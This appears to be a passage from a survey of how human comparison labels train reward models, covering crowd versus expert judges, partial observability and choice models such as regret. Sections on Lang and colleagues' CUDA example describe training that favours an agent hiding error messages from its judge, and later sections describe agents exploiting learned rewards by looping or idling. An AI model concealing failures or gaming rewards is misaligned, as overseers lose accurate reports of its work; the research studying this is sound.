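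Effort may explain this better than expertise. Most topics were everyday ones, such as how to make sloe gin, and the instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned 60p per pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. Workers also seem to have relied on a general impression instead of checking. When Hosking and colleagues showed a response next to the wrong prompt, workers marked it as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

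The researchers knew what they were looking for, which may have widened the gap. The error rates are specific to 2023 models, but there is less reason to expect the effect of a confident tone on hurried readers to change.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. In 2,885 cases, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' in 23.6% of these cases, counting a tie as a verdict, and the two groups named opposite winners in 9.2%.

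Ordinary disagreement between judges could produce that result even if expertise had no effect. The two experts disagreed with each other in 50.1% of all cases. Suppose that experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, and that each judge picked the better response two times in three and was otherwise equally likely to call a tie or pick the worse one. Any two judges would then disagree in 50% of cases. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the pairs would give different verdicts 20% of the time and name opposite winners 9.9% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones. MultiPref has only two judges of each kind per case, so Jha could not measure how often two groups of crowd workers would contradict each other.

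Jha also found that switching from crowd labels to expert labels changed each AI model's win rate by less than 3 percentage points and left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Together, the results suggest that screening for expertise made little difference to the average label. Jha does not break the results down by field, so the difference could still be large on medical, legal or programming questions.

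*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has the baseline that MultiPref lacks, though for a different task, labelling texts by category. Its human coders agreed with each other more than its 165 crowd workers agreed with them, on both the easier and the harder tasks, so preparation or expertise did matter there. The language models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

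### When judges see only part of what happened

Even an expert can't judge what the display leaves out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an AI agent can see all of its surroundings but the judge sees only a partial record, such as a log file.

Write $s$ for everything that happened in a run and $G(s)$ for its return, the total reward it earned by the judge's own values. The judge sees only an observation $o$. From it they form a belief $B(s \mid o)$, a probability for each run that might lie behind it, and they value the observation at the average return under that belief:

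$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The judge then compares two observations by the usual rule, where the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow value:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[V(o) - V(o')]\big)$$

A standard learner assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats $V(o)$ as $G(s)$. If each run always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data the learner recovers how good each run looks to the judge, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning on those scores then finds the policy that looks best to the judge.

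In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10 more, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the judge dislikes concealment. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them.

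If the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely, they value the log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$, compared with −4 for an open failure. Hiding the error therefore makes a failed run look 2 points better when it is really 1 point worse. If the installation succeeds half the time, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
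| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stop after the drivers | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Training on the judge's comparisons selects the second policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy leads the judge to overestimate its results by more than the best policy does, and looks better as a result. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The judge need not be gullible either, because with these rewards, hiding errors makes a policy look better unless the judge is more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure.

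A very suspicious judge causes a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers and earn 1, but this produces a quiet log, which the judge values at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA openly is worth only −2.5, but the judge values it correctly, so training selects the attempt even though it will probably fail. This is called overjustification, where the agent gives up real reward so that the judge won't underestimate it. The paper compares it to a student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next.

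Lang and colleagues prove that when each run produces a fixed observation, and the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these two failures. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification.

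An exception is a judge who knows exactly which policy produced the run, understands the environment perfectly and reasons without error. That judge's beliefs are right on average, so the policy that looks best to them is the best. But nobody knows a policy exactly while training is still changing it.

### Can the learner correct for the judge's view?

If the learner knew the judge's beliefs, it could stop assuming that the judge saw everything. Lang and colleagues show how far this helps. Take the true returns and add any other set of returns that averages to zero, under the judge's belief, for every possible observation. The judge would make exactly the same choices. No amount of data can separate the two, so the learner can recover the returns only up to this ambiguity. In symbols, it can add any element of

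$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

where $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the returns that average to zero for every observation, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the only member of both is zero, the comparisons settle the returns up to a constant, and with them the best policy.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner could raise the reward for success with suppression by 10, lower the reward for success without it by 10, and still predict the same choices from the judge. So even a learner that knows the judge's beliefs perfectly could end up rewarding the agent for hiding errors.

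A second example has no such ambiguity. The agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the library NumPy. NumPy's installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. A trusting judge gives the agent credit even if it skipped the installation, while a suspicious one pushes it to print pages of unwanted output. But rewards add up over the steps of a run, so the learner can work out the value of stopping after Python from other runs with clear logs, then find the value of the silent success by subtraction.

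The researchers tested both examples with a simulated judge, using two settings for each. The standard method chose a suboptimal policy in all four tests. The method that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory did not determine the answer.

These tests gave the learner the judge's exact beliefs, which no developer has. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, though how small depends on the problem. In the example of the polished wrong answer, the learner can recover the true difference of 2.5 if its model of the judges correctly sets the value of polish at 0.5 and the share who notice the error at 40%. If the model sets that share at 50%, the learner infers a difference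 of 1.48.

It's also unrealistic to assume that people have a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, the few properties of an output that a judge cares about. The judge has a weight for each feature and a belief about how strongly it is present, and values the output by multiplying each belief by its weight and adding the results. If the learner is given the beliefs, it can solve for the weights.

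In one of their short examples, a judge looks at four pieces of code. The features are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the judge misses it. Since the judge never believes that a vulnerability is present, their answers carry no information about that feature's weight, and a scoring function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the answers as well as one that penalises vulnerabilities.

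Showing the judge one more piece of code, with a vulnerability that they do spot, fixes this. Suppose the judge gives 2 to the valid code whose vulnerability they missed and −4 to equally valid code whose vulnerability they saw. The judge believes that only the second has a vulnerability and that the two are otherwise the same, so the weight of a vulnerability is −6. The learner can now correct the first value from 2 to −4, even though the judge never noticed the mistake. A learner that ignored the judge's beliefs would have very different values for two pieces of code with the same features, and might give both the average, −1.

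So judges don't have to catch every fault, but they must catch each kind of fault sometimes. The correction also requires something that can find the vulnerability the judge missed, since otherwise the learner could not identify which piece of code to correct. Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model for this, with its internal representations as the features. To estimate what the judge believed, they suggest running the same model on only what the judge saw, prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might have similar blind spots.

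They ran no experiments, and they call the belief estimates the most speculative part of the proposal. The method relies on a model's internal representations, and a prompt can make the model answer like an ordinary reader without removing its additional knowledge from those representations. A later section covers simpler ways to include a judge's knowledge in the choice model.

### Experts for some questions

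The direct remedy is to find judges who notice the error. Experts cost more, so the choice depends on how many non-expert labels it takes to match one expert label. In the worked example, an expert who always notices the error picks the correct answer 92% of the time. If 40% of non-experts notice it, a majority vote of about 53 of them is equally reliable. If 30% notice, it takes about 300, and below 22%, no number is enough. These figures only cover which answer is ranked higher. Even when 40% notice, adding more non-experts doesn't raise the estimated difference in reward between the answers from 0.39 to 2.5.

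Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the same trade-off by experiment. They trained a language model to answer two-way classification questions, using a mixture of correct labels priced at a notional $1 and unreliable ones at $0.10. The model trained on the unreliable labels first and the correct ones second. The best mixture depended on the budget:

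| Budget | Best share of unreliable labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget buys too few correct labels to learn from. Once there are plenty of unreliable labels, another one adds almost nothing, and the money is better spent on correct ones. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, which suggests that developers of today's much more capable models should favour quality over quantity even more.

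Mallen and Belrose took their unreliable labels from a small language model, not from people, and they did not use comparisons. Crowd workers who all trust a confident tone might be a worse source of labels than the small model at the same accuracy, because a reward model can learn the pattern in their errors. If so, the case for spending on experts would be stronger.

Developers don't have to send every question to an expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to choose which cases experts see when the task is labelling texts. Several language models label the same texts, and the experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. In one version, the experts label those cases and explain why, and a language model turns their explanations into written rules for labelling the rest. With this method, an error that all the models share would never reach an expert.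 Choosing questions by how closely matched the two competing systems are would not be a good substitute. In MultiPref, the expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when one system was much better than the other (51%) as when the two were close (48%).

Experts need preparation too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, reports difficulty finding people who could reliably judge answers requiring specialist knowledge or difficult reasoning. The instructions were rewritten after pilot rounds, and the rate of unanimous agreement among judges on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

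### More time, more evidence or help from AI

Giving non-experts more time should help with errors that anyone could find. Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much per pair for error checking as for an overall score. When workers had to look for specific errors first, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. A checklist can therefore make judges give more weight to the errors they find, but not to those they miss, and these workers missed most of the factual errors in assertive text.

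Giving judges better evidence, where possible, removes the cause of the problem. In the CUDA example, a log that the agent can't alter would make hiding errors pointless. But real logs can run to thousands of lines, so judges may not have time to read a complete record. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow judgements based on the full record with many quick ones based on a summary. They also suggest letting judges question the AI system about what it did, which would require a way to tell whether its answers match what it knows.

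AI models can also check facts for the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, found that people and language models working together produced better preference labels than either did alone. The improvement over people alone was largest on tasks with objectively right answers, where a model with search and other tools is good at checking answers.

Judges who are given help may defer to it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers who saw a language model's suggested labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved their answers towards those suggestions. The paper leaves open whether experts would resist them better. If many judges see suggestions from the same model, its mistakes will appear in all their labels, and their agreement will no longer be a sign that they are right.

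Using an AI judge as a cheap substitute for an expert without testing it would also be a mistake. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref comparisons, and each agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The reason is unclear, but one possibility Jha raises is that developers trained these models on crowd workers' preferences.

### Asking about something the judge can see

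Another approach is to keep the non-experts but ask them a different question. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) wanted to know which of several queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, correctly expressed a request in English. Non-programmers can't compare the queries directly, and the differences can be subtle enough to fool even programmers.

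One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. To expose the fault, the researchers' program can build a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", and the correct one doesn't. A non-expert can see that neither Alice has both pets, so their choice of result shows which query is wrong.

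The full procedure works like this:

1. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, proposes up to 16 different queries and gives each a starting probability.
2. A program searches for a small database on which the likeliest queries return different results.
3. A person reads the request and the database and picks the correct result.
4. The program raises the probability of the queries that return that result and lowers the others, allowing for the chance that the person made a mistake.
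5. It asks up to three such questions per person, then combines the answers from everyone who saw the request.

Eleven university students with no SQL experience worked through 240 requests. They picked the correct result 72% of the time. The final query was right for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice and 75% for the original labels, which database experts wrote.

Combining answers makes up for the students' mistakes. As an invented example, suppose Codex assigns the wrong query a 60% chance of being correct and the right one 40%, and a student picks the correct result 72% of the time. One answer in favour of the right query raises its chance to 63%, and a second raises it to 82%.

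The tie with the experts calls for some caution because the researchers used their own system to set the standard of correctness. In doing so they corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels, and the experts' 75% is the share left uncorrected. The lead author of the original dataset endorsed the corrections, but a standard built with one method may favour that method. Many of the corrections also involved cases that the experts had deliberately simplified, such as what to return when two people share the youngest age.

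The students earned $15 for each batch of 30 requests, plus up to $10 for accuracy. They completed 20 batches, so the labels cost between $1.25 and $2.08 per request. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether this was cheaper than hiring experts. Some students found the work so boring that they would not do it again.

The method works because a person can check what a query does on a small example. It also suits other kinds of code, and perhaps spreadsheets or robot plans that can be run in simulation. It would not help a judge assess whether code is efficient or easy to maintain. Nor would it help a judge compare two doses of a medicine, because there is no harmless small-scale way to try them. With queries, the method did worst on the hardest requests, where 47% of the final answers were right.

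### When non-experts are the right judges

Developers usually use non-experts because they cost less. Hosking and colleagues paid 30p for an overall judgement of two responses, and at that price a developer can cover far more subjects and styles of request than a small group of specialists could. On subjects where most people notice most errors, this breadth may well be worth more than the specialists' precision.

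Non-experts may also be the people the system is for. A doctor can tell whether an explanation of a drug is correct but cannot easily tell whether a worried patient would understand it. If the developer wants to measure the patient's reaction, a doctor's guess at it is a less reliable label than the patient's own judgment. A developer who needs both kinds of judgment can ask doctors which answer is correct and patients which is clearer, instead of asking either group which is better overall. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give clarity relative to correctness, a decision that a single overall comparison would have left to each judge.

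## Deciding what a judge compares in a stretch of behaviour

A learner can misread even a judge who sees everything and understands the task, because people can sensibly compare two short stretches of behaviour in more than one way. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination. In segment A, it starts ten steps away and takes two steps towards the destination. In segment B, it starts three steps away and takes one step back, then one step forward.

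The robot lost 2 points in each segment. It made better decisions in A but ended up closer to the destination in B. A judge could reasonably call the segments equal, prefer A or prefer B, so learning from the judge's answer requires an assumption about what the judge is comparing.

### Rewards, decisions and prospects

The standard choice model uses the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

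$$R(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward models by assuming that a judge prefers the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward, and most later researchers did the same. A judge who uses this rule ignores where the agent started, where it ended up and what else it could have done.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state, meaning the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from there on. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

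$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

The first term is what a perfect agent could have collected from the start. The bracket is what this agent collected, plus the most it can still collect. A flawless segment has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes it positive. The judge tends to choose the segment with less regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

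The expression in brackets alone gives a third rule. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call it the bootstrapped return and replace $V^*$ with the judge's beliefs about the future, right or wrong. A judge who uses this rule considers the rewards so far and the agent's prospects, but makes no allowance for a bad start.

For the delivery robot, the three rules give three different answers:

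| What the judge compares | Segment A | Segment B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −5 | 0.7% |

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with partial return using a car near a brick wall. In one segment, the car speeds towards the wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −100. The first segment ends before any penalty, so its partial return is 0, while the second segment's is −5. A learner that assumes partial return therefore predicts that judges will choose the car that is about to crash 99% of the time.

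Regret reverses this ranking. The first car started out safe, with a value of 0, and ended facing an unavoidable crash, with a value of −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its starting value was −5 and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving too.

Luck complicates the definition. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so that buying it loses 1 on average. An agent that buys the winning ticket has made a bad decision with a good result. To measure the decision alone, Knox and colleagues use $Q^*(s,a)$, the average total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving perfectly afterwards. The difference

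$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

is the optimal advantage of the action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, and a segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Buying the ticket then has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how the question is put, which the next section takes up.

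### What unlimited choices can settle

Suppose a judge follows one of these rules exactly and compares every possible pair of segments an unlimited number of times. The rule is identifiable if the answers are enough to determine which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable and that partial return often isn't.

The first counterexample is a gamble. The agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the risk is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a judge who compares partial returns without making mistakes ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss, so these answers can't show whether the agent should take the risk.

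Under regret, by contrast, a judge prefers both risky segments to the safe one when the prize is 11, including the segment where the agent loses 10, because the risk was worth taking. When the prize is 9, the judge prefers the safe segment to both risky ones. Judging this way means ignoring whether the agent won or lost, which is hard for someone who has just watched it happen.

Partial return can still work here if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge errs at the rate that Bradley-Terry predicts, with a rationality parameter of 0.1, they choose nothing over the loss of 10 in 73% of comparisons. They choose a prize of 11 over nothing in 75%, but a prize of 9 in only 71%. The learner can tell from these rates whether the prize or the loss is larger. This works only if the judge's errors follow the formula closely. If people are slightly more careful about losses than gains, the learner could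 overestimate the loss and play safe when it should not.

A judge's rankings can also mislead the learner when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose quitting brings an immediate penalty of 4, while finishing the job takes two more steps. If each step has a penalty of 1, the agent should finish, for a total penalty of 2. If each step has a penalty of 3, the agent should quit, because finishing would bring a total penalty of 6. But a judge who sees one step at a time and never errs prefers taking a step to quitting in both cases, because each comparison includes the penalty for only one step.

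Another problem remains even when the judge makes the expected mistakes. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $cT$ to the partial return of every segment with $T$ steps. If two segments have the same length, the constant cancels and the judge's choices stay the same. But the constant can change what the agent should do. The delivery robot loses 1 point per step, so it should hurry. If the learner scores every step 2 points too high, the robot gains 1 point per step and, according to those scores, should never arrive.

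Knox and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments. Partial return performed catastrophically on tasks that can end at different times, with both simulated and human choices. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every run the same length. They can also let segments continue after the task ends, with a reward fixed at 0 for every further step. The constant then affects fewer steps in a segment where the robot arrives early, so it no longer cancels when segments are compared.

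Regret doesn't have this problem, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which decisions count as mistakes. Regret is identifiable because its lowest possible value is 0, and only flawless segments reach it. If the judge compares every pair often enough, the learner can find the segments that no other segment beats more than half the time, and learn the best actions from them. The judge's errors needn't follow the logistic formula, as long as the judge chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal.

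The proof shows how informative a judge would be if they followed the rule. Whether people do follow it is a separate matter.

### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. After playing the game, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments of play. They could answer "same", which counted as half a vote for each segment, or "can't tell", which the researchers discarded.

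The researchers also removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret, and test which predicted the choices better. They used the cross-entropy loss on comparisons that they had held back when setting the scale of the rewards:

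| Choice model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the observed choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for chance. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on an answer of "same".

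A separate check supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in the segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment in which the van's position improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

The researchers then trained agents on the choices. With about 180 or more comparisons, both choice models always led to near-optimal behaviour, though regret usually did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, regret reached near-optimal behaviour more often. So in this game, using the wrong choice model mostly meant that more labels were needed. But partial return had done worse than random driving on the first batch of pairs, and the researchers collected a second batch solely to improve learning with it.

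The game was also small, and the learner only had to find the weights of six features. On a larger task, there might never be enough comparisons to make up for the wrong model. The participants also knew the rewards in dollars, after a lesson and some practice. People judging something less familiar might look ahead less or make mistakes when they do.

Regret is also harder to use because its formula contains $V^*$, which depends on the reward function the learner is still trying to find. Each change to the rewards therefore changes what counts as the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ using a set of policies prepared in advance, which worked for their grid but may be difficult in complex tasks. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a choice model that falls between partial return and regret. This model takes account of the value of the last state and action, and might need to assume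 much less about how the environment works than regret does.

### Mistaking good decisions for rewards

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why so many systems trained on partial return work even if people judge decisions. Regret and partial return are both sums over the steps of a segment, so the same program can fit either one. If the judge's choices follow regret, the program learns a function that approximates the optimal advantage, even though the developer calls it a reward.

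An agent can use the exact optimal advantage as its reward and still learn the best behaviour. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent maximises its total by always taking the best action. For the delivery robot, a step towards the destination scores 0. A step away scores −2, because it adds two steps to the trip, the step itself and another to undo it. The robot therefore heads straight for its destination, as it would under the true reward. It may even learn faster, because each score immediately shows whether the step was right. In simulations across 100 small environments, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

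Errors in the learned scores cause the trouble, particularly the unknown constant. If every score is 1.5 too high, a step towards the destination earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so the robot can step back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. If every score is too low, the robot will try to finish as soon as possible, which is fine for a delivery but bad for an agent that is supposed to keep going.

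Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether an agent could gain by going round in a loop and whether the task should end. Including zero-reward steps after the end of the task brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not fully correct it.

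The paper also reinterprets how developers trained language models such as ChatGPT, where each response gets a single score. If that score is a reward, training on it ignores the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may lead to a much better answer. If the judge scored only the immediate help, a learner that treats the score as the response's full worth will undervalue the question.

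We also can't tell from the data how much later responses should matter. Reinforcement learning sets this with a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for each step it lies in the future. A segment with only one response has no later rewards to discount, so partial return predicts the same choices for every value of $\gamma$.

Both difficulties disappear if we assume the judge compares regret. If the judge prefers the response that best serves the whole conversation, the learned score already accounts for what comes later, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The training program stays the same, but its scores have a different meaning. Since the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the starting value also cancels out, and what matters is whether the judge looked ahead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large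 Language Models* (2026) argues that judges often look ahead, and that they may prefer unfinished reasoning that has earned no reward yet if they expect it to end well.

This defence of current practice depends on what the judges had in mind. A contractor choosing the more useful of two replies may well reject the clarifying question, and the fitted scores would look equally valid. Knox and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that partial return is safe to rely on.

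### Mistaking prospects for rewards

A judge who compares prospects can cause worse problems than one who compares decisions. Regret subtracts the value of the starting point, so the robot can't gain by retreating and then advancing again. The bootstrapped return doesn't subtract it. If the learner treats a promising position as rewarding in itself, the robot may collect that reward on every step it stays there.

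Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe this can be in an example with three states. An agent waits in an idle state, where each attempt to leave has a small chance of taking it to a doorstep. Each step at the doorstep gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can enter the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the idle state.

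Suppose the chance of leaving the idle state is 1% per step and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the reward model gives the doorstep a score of 5, only a twentieth of the goal's score, because judges like to see the agent there. Under the learned scores, always moving on averages 1.03 per step and staying on the doorstep earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

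Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing reward and value to any fixed degree has this effect once the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit. They also show how the mixing arises. Suppose judges compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they use partial return and fits a score to each state. The learned score is then the judge's value function plus a constant. With longer segments, the learner recovers a mixture of value and reward.

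Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The reward model gave credit for reaching the top, which the agent could do repeatedly, while finishing the level would have ended the game. In Enduro, by contrast, credit for progress happened to help.

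### Learning behaviour without a reward model

If judges' choices reveal which decisions are good, a developer can skip the reward model and train the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this using a result about policies that keep some randomness. For the best such policy $\pi^*$, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

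$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how random the policy is. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy. Leaving out discounting, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{\text{chosen}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\text{rejected}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and the policy would take the chosen segment's actions with a combined probability of 0.25 and the rejected segment's actions with a combined probability of 0.05. The formula then predicts that the judge picks the chosen segment 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 83% of the time. Training raises this figure by making the chosen actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

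Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is the special case where each segment is one response and both responses answer the same prompt. The general method also covers sequences of actions. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy when given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model.

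They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the learner had the positions of the arm and objects, and one comparison for every two segments, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same sparse comparisons, it did about as well as a method that first learned a reward, while training 1.6 times faster and using less than a quarter as many parameters. But the labels came from a program that calculated regret, not from people.

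The results with real people were mixed. On one dataset for the one-legged Hopper, the method scored 109, while the method that learned a reward assuming partial return scored 89. On one dataset for the two-legged Walker, it scored 48 and the reward-learning method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker labels may not follow regret, because one person made them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible and shows the risk of building one choice model into the policy. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still uses this method to learn from crowds, because it avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

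### When judges doubt the agent

Regret measures decisions against perfect behaviour, but a judge may not expect the agent to behave perfectly. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. A judge who thinks the car might drift will prefer the inland road, even though they want to arrive quickly. A learner that assumes the judge compares behaviour by regret would infer that the judge dislikes the cliff road itself.

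Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the judge expects the agent to follow after training:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{A} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{B} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_b}$ measures how much better an action is than what the expected agent would do on average, assuming that this imperfect agent chooses every later action. If the judge expects a perfect agent, the formula reduces to the regret model.

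Dandekar and colleagues also ask what judges ought to believe. Their answer is whatever leads to the best policy that training can produce from the segments on offer. For an agent that will always be clumsy, a judge who imagines perfect driving gives bad advice. Suppose the judge's estimate of how good one action is in one state differs from this ideal by $\delta$. If $J^*$ is the total reward the agent could have earned on average, then training on the judge's answers produces a policy that earns at least

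$$J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 causes a loss of at most 10. With 0.99, the loss can reach 100, because the agent may meet the same state many times. The proof assumes one-step segments, a judge who never errs in applying their beliefs, and an agent that obeys every preference. The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest one. This extension can fail when two errors concern the same state, because a judge who overrates a bad action by $\delta$ and underrates the best one by $\delta$ can cause a loss of twice the bound.

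A simulation shows how much worse an agent performs when the judge is wrong about how often it acts at random. The agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to a goal while avoiding two cliff squares, and takes a random action with some fixed probability. A simulated judge labels 100 random runs, assuming a value for that probability that may be wrong. The table gives the agent's average return after contrastive preference learning from those labels.

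| Randomness the judge assumes | Agent's true randomness: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the judge's belief was correct. The exception is the agent with a randomness of 0.1, which earned twice as much when the judge assumed it was flawless. A flawless agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points when the judge doubted it, whereas a clumsy agent lost 0.4 or 1.1 when the judge assumed it was flawless. Assuming that the agent was flawless was therefore a fairly safe default in this grid.

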